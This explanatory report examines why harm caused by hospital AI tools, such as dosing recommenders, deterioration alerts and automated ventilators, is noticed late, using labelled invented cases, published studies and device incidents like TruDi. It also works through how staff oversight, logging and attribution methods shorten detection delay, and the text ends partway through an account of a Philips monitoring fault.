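# Delayed Detection of AI-Caused Deterioration in Hospital Patients and the Role of Clinical Staff Oversight

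## How hospital wards watch patients and where AI enters

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will get worse, recommend treatment, draft medical records and adjust machines such as ventilators. A mistake by one of these systems can make a patient sicker. Because the harm may resemble ordinary illness, doctors and nurses can take hours to notice that something is wrong and days to connect it with the software. AI-caused deterioration is a worsening that would not have happened, or would have been milder, if the system had worked correctly. Detection delay is the time staff take to recognise either the deterioration or that the system caused it.

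In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman with diabetes is recovering from bowel surgery on a general ward. Her doctors stopped her steroid, which raises blood sugar, that morning, but the medication list still shows it. At nine in the evening, a dosing tool uses that list and recommends 30 units of long-acting insulin, when 18 would have been right. A doctor covering four wards approves the dose. A nurse gives it at ten and takes a set of readings, all of them normal. At two in the morning, her pulse is slightly fast and she mumbles when the nurse speaks to her, as people often do at that hour. At six, nobody can wake her. A finger-prick test shows dangerously low blood sugar, and she spends the next day in intensive care. The team blames her poor appetite. Two days later, a pharmacist reviewing her chart notices the outdated steroid entry.

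Nine hours passed between the recommendation and the discovery that she was ill, and two more days passed before anyone suspected the tool. The nurse had checked her on schedule, but the two o'clock check revealed little, for reasons related to how wards watch their patients, with or without AI.

### How staff notice that a patient is getting worse

On most wards, nurses measure patients' vital signs by hand, with several hours between checks. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, sets a minimum of six observations: heart rate, breathing rate, systolic blood pressure, temperature, level of consciousness and oxygen saturation (how much oxygen the blood is carrying). Staff should repeat them at least every 12 hours, and more often once a reading is abnormal. In practice, western hospitals usually do manual checks more often than that, every four to six hours,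 according to *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, a 2026 trial report.

Patients can deteriorate between checks. The same report cites work by Sun and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic, who attached continuous monitors to ward patients after surgery. A fifth of the patients had low oxygen for ten minutes or more in every hour. Nurses' routine checks missed 90% of the low-oxygen episodes and about half of the episodes of low blood pressure.

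Bijan Teja, an intensive care doctor at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, says in BetaKit's *Meet the St. Michael’s Hospital doctors building an AI tool* that a ward collects vital signs every four hours and blood results perhaps once a day, while the intensive care unit collects data every minute. In the European Surgical Outcomes Study, cited in *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, 73% of the patients who died in hospital had never entered an intensive care unit. *Guidelines on Recognizing and Responding to Clinical Deterioration Outside the ICU* (Honarmand, Sebat and Wax, 2024), written by an expert panel, makes no recommendation for or against routine continuous monitoring of unselected ward patients.

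To turn scattered readings into a decision, wards use an early warning score, a number computed from vital signs that staff use to judge when to call for help. Morgan and colleagues introduced the first such chart in 1997, as *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* recounts. Hospitals in England use NEWS2, the 2017 version of the National Early Warning Score. The arithmetic, which the Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* sets out, is simple. Each of the six measurements earns more points the further it lies from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more. The total determines how soon the nurse comes back and who else comes, under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017):

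| NEWS2 score | Staff repeat the readings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any single measurement | At least hourly | The patient's own medical team reviews |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | Urgent assessment by staff competent in acute illness |
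| 7 or more | Continuously | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

New confusion alone scores three points on NEWS2. If the nurse had recorded the mumbling at two in the morning as confusion, the chart would have required hourly checks and a doctor. The nurse recorded it as sleepiness, which scored nothing, and the fast pulse added only one point. The patient's blood sugar could not have raised the score directly because NEWS2 does not include it. NICE lists blood glucose as an extra test to consider in specific circumstances.

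The score can also stay the same while a patient gets worse. It counts whether a patient receives extra oxygen but not how much, so a patient who needs more overnight may gain no further points. For patients with COVID-19, the Royal College of Physicians therefore advises staff to call for help at any increase in oxygen, whatever the total score.

Early warning scores are moderately good at separating patients who will deteriorate from those who will not. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, a 2026 paper, reports that commonly used scores reach between 0.62 and 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, and that they often detect fewer than a quarter of events. Results vary widely between hospitals. Part of the problem is that staff often enter the data late or inconsistently.

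This report treats NEWS2 as a traditional score rather than as AI. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) distinguishes traditional scores, whose points experts fix in advance, from machine-learning models, which derive their weights from patterns in past data. A nurse can recalculate a NEWS2 score on paper, but few nurses could do that for a learned model.

Blood tests provide some of the information that vital signs don't, but the results take time, and someone has to order the tests. The ward round, when doctors go from bed to bed, usually in the morning, is often the first time anyone compares today's results with yesterday's and asks whether the plan still makes sense. A problem that starts in the evening and stays under the score's thresholds may go unnoticed until then.

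Staff also notice things that charts don't record. NICE asks hospitals to respond to clinical concern as well as to a score. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 articles on this kind of concern and describes it as a sense of knowing the patient, which nurses build by assessing, sensing and recognising cues. It often comes before any measurable change. In records the review cites from one hospital, worry rather than a threshold prompted nearly a quarter of the calls to the emergency team. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, says in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that the sign may be just how a patient's skin looks or feels. In the same article, Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, points out that predictive models mostly work from the electronic record, which leaves out how a patient walks or answers questions.

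A nurse's worry helps only if the nurse acts on it. Byrne and colleagues cite a study in which many nurses failed to call the emergency team even though they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria. In England, Martha's Rule lets patients and families ask for an urgent review, and lets staff ask for one from a different team. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after hospital staff failed to act on her family's concerns. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), staff made 1,781 calls up to February 2026, and 61% of those helped identify acute deterioration. For the roughly 10,500 calls from patients and families, the share works out at about 28%, or almost 3,000 calls. A lower share is to be expected from people without clinical training.

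All of these signals are meant to bring a rapid response team to the bedside. These teams often include nurses, respiratory therapists and physicians, as *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration* describes, and they bring intensive care skills to patients outside the intensive care unit. Honarmand and colleagues strongly recommend that every hospital have such a team, with explicit criteria for calling it. The team comes only when called, so it will not reach a patient whose deterioration is missed by the readings, the score and the nurse.

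### Four ways an AI system reaches the patient

AI is now a routine part of this arrangement in the United States. The federal health technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to forecast inpatients' risks or the course of their condition. Generative AI, which writes text, was built into the electronic record at 31.5% of hospitals that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

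Detection delay depends less on the technique inside an AI system than on how the system's output reaches the patient and whether a person is involved along the way. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines human oversight as active involvement by someone who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. In one common arrangement, a human in the loop must approve an output before it takes effect. In another, a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. The doctor who approved 30 units of insulin was in the loop, but the patient still got the wrong dose. How well either arrangement works depends on how much time, knowledge and authority the person has.

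**Systems that predict and alert.** RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, has introduced the Epic Deterioration Index across 11 hospitals. Epic is one of the largest American suppliers of electronic records, and its index estimates a patient's risk of serious decline from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The software recalculates the risk every 15 minutes and notifies the rapid response team directly when a patient enters the highest category. Other hospitals have staff check the alerts first. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, described to Scientific American a central monitoring team that sends alerts to bedside staff, who must then check them one by one.

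The software sends alerts without human approval, but treatment changes only when a clinician decides to change it. A clinician can therefore catch a wrong alert before it affects treatment, but when the software wrongly gives a low score, it sends no alert for anyone to review. The software recalculates risk every 15 minutes, which can make monitoring seem more frequent than it is. If nurses take vital signs every four hours, it may calculate the risk about 16 times from the same readings.

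**Systems that recommend treatment** include the insulin tool in the invented case. Wells and Park describe the work such systems create through Susan, a fictional nurse whose night shift they assembled from the experiences of real nurses. She checks the AI-generated orders for one of her patients for errors and suggests corrections. In this arrangement, the simplest form of keeping a human in the loop, a clinician sees the recommendation first, and it has no effect until someone with the authority to accept it does so.

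The line between alerting staff and recommending treatment is thin. If a hospital's protocol attaches a fixed treatment to an alert, staff may take the alert as an order. The requirement for human approval can also be removed. Scientific American reports that Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, and that physician associations have objected to the loss of human oversight. The pilot is not a hospital system, but nothing in the technology prevents its use in hospitals.

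**Systems that draft or summarise records.** During a ten-week pilot on one inpatient unit at Stanford Health Care, a tool called MedAgentBrief summarised each patient's hospital stay every night. It drafted the summary from the patient's history and latest note, checked the draft against the earlier notes in order, and added citations. The 11 physicians taking part received the drafts by secure email and chose whether to use them, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

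The physician sees the draft first, and it enters the record only with the physician's consent. An error in the summary can cause harm later, when a colleague relies on it to decide about a drug or a follow-up test. That colleague took no part in the approval and may have no reason to think that software wrote the summary or left something out. Other software may also use the record, as the dosing tool did with the outdated medication list.

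**Systems that adjust a device.** IntelliVent-ASV is a ventilator mode in which clinicians set targets and the machine alters its own settings to meet them. The review *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury* describes how it adjusts the volume of air per minute according to the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, and the oxygen supply according to the saturation reading. A 2026 analysis, *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*, reports that intensive care units in Delft, Hoorn, Amsterdam and Zürich have used it in a trial, with three hours in this mode and three in a conventional one. Such closed-loop control need not involve machine learning, and the lung injury review treats it as related to AI. This report includes it because it changes a patient's treatment directly.

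The ventilator applies each new setting before a nurse or doctor sees it on the screen, so staff are on the loop. Continuous monitoring in intensive care helps them oversee it. However, *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* notes that these systems keep patients within protective limits with fewer manual adjustments. Staff therefore have fewer occasions to look closely at the settings. The screen may not reveal an error either. If the oxygen sensor on the patient's finger reads too high, the ventilator turns the oxygen down and the display shows that the target has been met. Staff then need to take a blood sample or notice that the patient's colour looks wrong to find the error.

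## When a patient's deterioration counts as caused by an AI system

In the invented insulin case, the ward team blamed the woman's poor appetite. This was plausible because a patient who eats little can develop low blood sugar even on the right dose. Deciding whether the dosing tool made her ill requires a counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if she had eaten the same small supper but the tool had recommended 18 units instead of 30. Her deterioration was AI-caused if she would then have stayed well or had only a mild dip in blood sugar, but not if she would have ended up in intensive care anyway.

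The test compares what happened to the patient with what would have happened if the AI system had worked correctly, not with what would have happened without it. A dosing tool may prevent dozens of mistakes a year and still have injured a particular patient. The system includes the data it runs on, so it has not worked correctly if the tool calculates perfectly from an outdated medication list and recommends the wrong dose. Predictive software can work correctly without foreseeing every event. A model that gives no alert before a blood clot forms has made an error only if the patient's data contained warning signs that a sound model would have detected.

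### Errors without harm, and harm without errors

Many wrong AI outputs do not harm patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could ask a language model for advice. Physicians who reviewed the records judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations. The clinicians appeared to have followed it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, and they did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. However, these were outpatients, and half were between 18 and 39. A wrong drug is more likely to harm a frail patient on a hospital ward.

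Harm can also follow a correct output. Suppose a model correctly flags six patients in an hour, but the hospital has only one rapid response team and the last patient waits too long. This falls outside the definition of AI-caused deterioration because the model had no error to correct. The hospital would need more staff or a higher alert threshold to solve the problem.

Alerts for kidney injury may be a real example, although they follow a simple rule and are not AI. They notify clinicians when a patient's creatinine, a waste product in the blood, changes by a set amount. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial report, describes an earlier trial in which death rates at non-teaching hospitals were higher with the alerts than with usual care. According to the review *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, the researchers who ran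 the earlier trial believed the harm was real and suggested unnecessary intravenous treatment as one explanation. An alert can correctly identify kidney injury and still prompt a treatment that leaves the patient worse off. Most studies in the review found no effect on deaths, so the result may not apply to other hospitals.

Illness alone can also cause deterioration. Some patients with pneumonia get worse even when their care is faultless. On a ward with many seriously ill patients and software producing outputs around the clock, some errors will occur shortly before a deterioration by coincidence.

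### Five stages from a weakness to an injury

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) uses five stages to trace whether and how an error reaches a patient. An upstream vulnerability, such as poor data or a software change, first affects the AI's behaviour. People then handle the output, their response changes a decision about care, and that decision may harm the patient.

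In an invented case, a 76-year-old man with a weak heart comes to a hospital with pneumonia. The evidence of his heart failure is in a letter from another hospital, which someone scanned into his record as an image. The hospital's fluid tool cannot read images. This is the upstream vulnerability, and it existed before he arrived.

At three in the afternoon his blood pressure falls. The tool recommends two litres of intravenous fluid over two hours. Given his heart condition, the right treatment would have been 250 millilitres followed by reassessment. The tool's weakness has now produced a wrong recommendation, and nothing on the screen marks it as doubtful.

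A doctor with four other patients waiting reads the recommendation. Two litres is a common amount for an adult with a severe infection, so the figure looks familiar and she approves it within a minute. If she had opened the scanned letter or asked the man about his heart, she would have caught the error. At the fourth stage, a nurse starts the infusion. The man's blood pressure rises a little, and the doctor puts off a planned call to intensive care. The wrong recommendation has now changed both the fluid order and a separate decision about when to call intensive care.

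By half past six the man is struggling to breathe because fluid has collected in his lungs, and he needs a ventilator. To apply the counterfactual test, a reviewer changes only the recommendation, from two litres to 250 millilitres, and asks how the rest of the afternoon would have gone. The man would probably not have needed the ventilator, but the reviewer can't be certain because pneumonia also makes people breathless.

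Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that real events may branch, repeat, skip a stage or stop partway, and that an AI output at the start of the pathway need not be the only cause of the injury at the end. Investigators can use the pathway to decide where to look for each piece of evidence. Nobody has yet tested prospectively whether hospitals that use it prevent more harm.

### Four hard cases

The definition is easy to apply when a tool recommends the wrong dose and a healthy patient falls ill an hour later. It is harder to apply when a model fails to raise an alarm it should have raised and staff might have missed the problem too. The patient is no worse off than on a ward without software, but may be much worse off than on a ward whose software works, though only if staff would have acted on the alarm and the treatment would have worked. Suppose a model misses 100 deteriorating patients. If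 staff would have responded promptly to 60 of the alarms, and prompt treatment would have spared half of those patients, then 30 deteriorations were AI-caused, although no one could identify which 30.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of how such misses arise. It examines a model in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, that predicts failure of the circulation or breathing. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the model's risk score should have been high. The average score was 0.18 when the last lactate test, a blood test for poor circulation, was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when the test was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried, so it tended to give low scores to patients whom staff were not worried about. These are the patients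 for whom a correct alarm would add the most, and the ones staff would be most likely to miss without any software.

A tool's error can still be a cause of harm when a doctor has approved the recommendation. In the fluid case, the man would have been spared if the tool had been right or if the doctor had refused, so both the error and the approval were causes. Blame is a separate question, and *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 paper on a system for treating sepsis, argues that clinical tools have made it harder to assign. Whether the error was a cause depends on what the doctor would have ordered without a wrong recommendation. If she would have given two litres anyway, the tool's error did not change the outcome. This is a real possibility, since reviewers in the Kenyan safety study found safety concerns in 37% of the notes that clinicians had written before they saw any advice.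 Those notes also let the reviewers see what the clinician was planning before the software gave advice, and few approval screens create such a record.

A false entry in a record can harm a patient long after it is written. The Kenyan model sometimes misread abbreviations, and in one case it interpreted FGC as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". If a clinician pasted an error like that into the notes, a doctor at another clinic could base a decision on it a year later. Any resulting deterioration would still be AI-caused, because the definition sets no time limit. But each reader's failure to check the entry, when they could have, would be another cause, and by then the hospital may have replaced the software.

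Finally, the patient may already be dying. Suppose a man has about three days to live, and a wrong AI recommendation leads to a dose of morphine that stops his breathing that night. The AI did not cause his terminal illness, but it caused the loss of his remaining days. If the dose made no difference to when or how he died, the error caused no deterioration. Doctors can seldom predict a death to the day, so a reviewer may only be able to judge how likely it is that the error caused harm. Clinical trials already make such judgments. *Remote Monitoring for Rheumatoid Arthritis Flare During Drug Tapering*, a 2026 study protocol, grades the link between a study procedure and an adverse event as unrelated, unlikely, possible, probable or definite, with a further category for events that nobody can assess. The link counts as possible if the event follows the procedure within a reasonable time but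 the patient's own illness may have contributed.

### The TruDi navigation system

A US dispute over the TruDi Navigation System shows how little can be settled when the evidence is thin. The device shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the device's software would use machine learning. In the device's first three years or so on the market, before that change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

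In most of the injuries, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one case fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. The AI Incident Database dates Erin Ralph's operation to 23 June 2022 (*Incident 1436*, 2026) and Donna Fernihough's to 19 May 2023 (*Incident 1528*). The same surgeon performed both. Ralph's stroke became apparent only after she left the hospital.

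Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the device, its AI and any alleged injury.

The jump from eight reports to at least 100 looks damning, but it cannot show that AI made the device more dangerous. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using such reports to measure how event rates change over time. Hospitals report some events and not others, nobody verifies that the device caused the harm, and the database does not record how often surgeons use a device. The reports came in at roughly nine times the earlier yearly rate. If surgeons were also using TruDi nine times as often, the risk per operation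 had not changed. (What incident databases leave out is a larger problem, which a later section takes up.)

It is also unclear whether the AI helped locate instruments. According to an Acclarent post that Reuters cites, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Tracking the tip of an instrument is a different task, and it could fail even if the AI worked perfectly. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a tracking failure in at least one version of the software, in which the screen showed the wrong position for a curette, a scraping instrument. The agency attributed the error to a software design change, and the record does not mention AI. The recall may not explain the strokes, since both lawsuits concern operations in which the surgeon widened the sinuses with a balloon.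 But it does mean that a wrong position on the screen is weak evidence that the AI in particular was at fault.

None of this rules out the device as a cause. Applying the counterfactual test would require a record of what the surgeon saw, which software version produced it, and where the instrument actually was. The public reports contain too little of this information to determine whether the device was a cause.

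### How hospitals can make attribution firmer

Hospitals can keep that kind of record with MedLog, a standard log that Noori and colleagues propose. It creates an entry each time a model runs. Its nine fields include the model's version, the data it received, the output it gave to staff and, where possible, what happened to the patient. In Bern, it produced 223,840 entries for 212 patients over 114 days. In the fluid case, such a log would show that the tool had no information about the man's heart and recommended two litres at three o'clock. It would also show whether the doctor opened the man's record before approving the recommendation.

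A log shows the order of events, but not whether one caused another. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test in 74% of the four-hour periods after an alarm and in 60% of comparison periods. The alarms may have prompted the tests. But as Noori and colleagues point out, the doctors may have noticed the same decline the model detected and ordered the tests on their own.

If the hospital has logged the model version and its inputs, a reviewer can correct the faulty input and run the tool again. If the dosing tool recommends 18 units once the old steroid entry is removed, the reviewer knows what a working system would have recommended. The reviewer still has to judge what staff would have done with that recommendation and how the patient would have responded. Hospitals also have a legal reason to keep this data. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*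 that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controls.

Comparing groups of patients can reveal harm that no single case would. In the kidney alert trial, a reviewer looking at one death might have found an accurate alert and a reasonable treatment. The excess deaths became visible only in comparison with patients whose doctors received no alerts. A hospital without such a group can compare patients before and after it introduces a system, but staffing, the mix of patients and reporting habits may change over the same period, as they may have with TruDi.

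Random assignment avoids most of that problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians in the Kenyan clinic network to work with or without a newer version of the advice tool. Among 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, with no clear difference after statistical adjustment. Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI.

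That is reassuring about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. If none of about 4,700 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,600, by a standard statistical rule. Clinicians used the earlier version of the tool in 36,670 consultations in three months, and at that rate about 23 of those patients would have been harmed. A trial also compares outcomes with and without the tool, so a tool that helps 20 patients and injures five will look like a success. The AI still caused those five injuries, and finding them requires reviewing individual cases.

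In *After harm involving AI*, Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026) suggest adapting the London Protocol, an established method for investigating clinical incidents. Investigators would trace the patient's care and use logs to reconstruct how the software's output affected each decision. Johnston and colleagues expect that this may require new obligations to keep the logs. Investigators would not need to explain every calculation inside the model, just as they do not need complete access to a doctor's thoughts.

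For the man with the weak heart, timing alone would make the link between the recommendation and his collapse "possible" on the trial scale, since pneumonia could also explain the collapse. A chest X-ray showing fluid rather than spreading infection would strengthen the case, as would a quick recovery after a drug that removes fluid. If the log also showed that the doctor had typed 250 millilitres into her own plan before the tool recommended two litres, a reviewer could reasonably rate the link "probable".

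## What detection delay is and how it adds up

After an AI system makes a harmful error, time passes before the patient's body reacts, before anyone records a sign, and before staff understand what the sign means. More time passes before they suspect the software. In an invented case, a 74-year-old man is in hospital with a broken hip. His kidneys have worsened since his last admission and now clear morphine slowly. A dosing tool uses the kidney test from that admission and recommends a slow-release morphine tablet at twice the right dose. A doctor approves the order, and a nurse gives him the tablet at 10:00.

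By 13:00 the man's breathing has begun to slow, but nobody is due to measure it. At 16:00 a nurse takes routine readings and charts 11 breaths a minute, which adds one point to his NEWS2 score. At 20:00 another nurse finds him hard to wake and breathing eight times a minute. The emergency team gives him a drug to reverse the morphine, withholds his next dose and blames his age and kidneys. At 09:00 the next day a pharmacist reviewing his drugs sees which kidney test the tool used. By 09:30 she has corrected the order and had the tool's morphine recommendations switched off.

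| Interval | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The wrong order (10:00) | The first effect on the body (13:00) | 3 hours |
| Recording | The first effect (13:00) | The first charted sign (16:00) | 3 hours |
| Recognition | The charted sign (16:00) | Staff realise he is deteriorating (20:00) | 4 hours |
| Tracing | Staff realise he is deteriorating (20:00) | Someone suspects the tool (09:00) | 13 hours |
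| Correction | Someone suspects the tool (09:00) | The hospital stops the error (09:30) | 30 minutes |
| **Total** | | | **23.5 hours** |

Onset depends on the treatment and the patient, and staff can do little to change it. Recording depends on how often someone checks the patient. Recognition took four hours in this case even though the nurse followed the rules, because the NEWS2 score was too low to require an earlier check. Tracing took longer than the other four intervals combined.

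Real cases may not follow this order. If the pharmacist had reviewed the drugs at 11:00, she could have suspected the tool while the man still felt well.

### Rescuing the patient without finding the source

In this case, staff recognised the deterioration 10 hours after the error and identified the tool as its source after 23 hours. Staff can end the first delay without ending the second. The emergency team did not need to know about the tool to save the man. If the pharmacist had been on leave, the patient might have gone home without anyone discovering the tool's error, and the tool would have made the same mistake with other patients.

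Nurses handled ordinary problems much the same way long before AI. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures, such as missing supplies and incorrect information, according to Psych Safety's summary of their 2003 paper, *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that the nurses in Tucker's research solved such problems quickly and went back to their patients, but rarely addressed the cause. Tucker said that getting each patient what they needed took everything the nurses had. A nurse that busy is unlikely to have time to investigate a dosing tool.

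Hospitals nevertheless depend on front-line staff to trace software errors. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 25 staff at three Sydney hospitals about errors that electronic records make possible, such as choosing the wrong dose from a drop-down menu. The hospitals learned of most of these errors from clinicians, and a pharmacist on the informatics team said that nothing else would alert the team to them. Nurses found the errors hard to spot because they had to infer from the record what the doctor had meant to prescribe. Kinlay and colleagues also cite research at two hospitals that found 493 such errors, only 13% of which staff had already noticed. Many of the rest may have been harmless. None of this research was about AI, but the same staff would have to trace errors caused by AI.

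Even when a clinician reports a problem, the report may contain little that investigators can use. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) points out that ordinary safety reports are not designed to preserve a model's inputs, outputs or version. A report on the man with the broken hip might describe his drowsiness after morphine but not mention the old kidney test.

### More frequent checks or faster tracing

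If nurses check a patient every T hours, the wait to find a new sign of deterioration ranges from almost zero, when it appears just before a check, to almost T hours, when it appears just after one. If the sign is equally likely to appear at any moment between checks, the average wait is T/2.

The man's readings were six hours apart, so the average wait for the next reading was three hours, which is also how long he waited. Hourly checks would cut the average to 30 minutes. That would save two and a half hours, about a tenth of the 23.5-hour total, but a ward of 30 patients would need 720 checks a day instead of 120. Even a continuous monitor could save only three hours on average, while halving the time spent on tracing would save six and a half.

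But an hour saved early in the case could have helped the man himself, who was getting worse, untreated, between 13:00 and 16:00. He was already awake again when tracing began, so faster tracing would mainly have protected other patients. More frequent checks might also have helped a nurse recognize the problem sooner, since a breathing rate that falls from 15 to 13 to 11 is more informative than a single reading of 11. Timing a check for the hours when a drug acts most strongly can reduce the delay to below the average, as a later section explains.

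The T/2 rule assumes that every check reveals the sign. If each check has only a probability p of revealing it, the average wait becomes T × (1/p − 1/2). With six-hourly checks that succeed half the time, the average wait is nine hours instead of three. The formula somewhat overestimates the wait for a patient who is steadily deteriorating, because each check is more likely to succeed than the one before.

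The same arithmetic applies to checks on the software itself. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, the chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital recalls that nobody monitored the models until the hospital began checking them once a year, which the officer now considers too crude. Even if an annual check were certain to find a fault, one that began at a random point in the year would run for six months on average before the check. Label lag, the wait before the true outcome is on record, adds to the delay. *Validation is not enough* gives a typical lag of one to three days for a deterioration model and three to 14 days for a sepsis model.

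### Silent failure

In a silent failure, the system keeps running and shows no sign that its output is wrong or missing. Other faults are obvious, such as a program crash or alerts so absurd that staff complain.

*Loud or Silent?* (2026) applies this distinction to single predictions by models that combine a heart ultrasound with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The ultrasound is often unavailable. If a model using only the ECG gives a 52% chance of a weak heart, a doctor can see that the prediction is uncertain. If it gives a 3% chance and the heart is weak, the error is silent because the prediction does not look uncertain.

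The best-documented hospital examples involve older alerts that follow fixed rules and do not use AI. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an investigation of four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One faulty alert was meant to remind doctors to test the thyroid of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert. It kept working for patients already on the drug, because their records retained the old code, and new patients would not have triggered it until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore fell so gradually that nobody noticed. In February 2013 the alert failed to appear while one of the researchers was demonstrating the system. The hospital fixed it the next day,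 by which time an estimated 9,774 alerts had failed to appear.

Two other faults at the same hospital were easier to notice. After a software upgrade, the system suggested mammograms and cholesterol tests for many patients, including a healthy two-month-old boy, and users reported it immediately. Users were almost as quick to report an alert that urged doctors to prescribe aspirin or similar drugs to patients who were already taking them, but finding the cause, a database problem in a separate service that classified drugs, took several weeks. The amiodarone fault took more than three years to discover and a day to fix, while most of the delay in the aspirin case came after the first complaint. To shorten its delays, a hospital needs to know whether they occur mostly before or after the first report.

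Hospitals rely on complaints to find faults, but complaints are a poor way to find silent ones. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, of whom 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and six had found any by reviewing performance reports. The sample was small and not representative. Noori and colleagues saw the same imbalance in Bern. Intensive care clinicians complained about the model's frequent alarms just after admission, but its misleadingly low scores were found only through the logs.

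Outside medicine, Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. The incidents range from a lawyer's invented citations to the British Post Office's accounting software, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate in hospitals. Any such collection also omits failures that nobody has found, a limitation that *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) acknowledges in its own data on an AI agent system. Known delays therefore probably understate the true ones.

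### How delay multiplies harm across patients

Suppose a dosing tool makes 200 recommendations a day, each for a different patient, and 1% of them are harmful. Two patients a day then receive a harmful recommendation. During the 13 hours of tracing in the morphine case, about one more patient would receive one. If discovery takes 60 days, 200 × 0.01 × 60 = 120 patients would.

Not all of these patients will be injured, since clinicians may reject some of the recommendations. But the number exposed grows in proportion to the delay, so detecting the problem after 10 days instead of 60 would cut that number from 120 to 20.

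This also gives a fairer comparison between checking patients more often and tracing errors faster. In the worst case, all 120 patients receive the wrong treatment and each deteriorates unrecognised until 10 hours after the order, as the man with the broken hip did. Together they spend 1,200 hours between error and recognition. Hourly checks would shorten the delay by two and a half hours per patient, or 300 hours in all. Finding the faulty tool after 30 days would prevent the error in 60 patients, which removes 600 hours. If the hospital discovers a fault within a day or two, bedside checks help more, because there are few later patients to protect.

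A low error rate makes the long delay more likely. If 50 doctors share the 200 daily recommendations equally, each sees four a day and a harmful one about every 25 days. After 60 days, a typical doctor has seen 240 recommendations, two or three of them harmful. The doctor probably hasn't recognised all the harmful ones and has little reason to suspect a pattern.

### The Philips heart monitoring failure

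A fault in a Philips heart monitoring service lasted two years. Patients wore a device that recorded their ECG outside hospital. Software processed the recordings and passed events to cardiology technicians, who reviewed them and reported the important ones to the clinician who had ordered the monitoring. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* states that the software did not correctly route some events from July 2022 to July 2024, so no technician reviewed them. Some were serious enough that they should have been reported to the clinician, including atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat, and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal.

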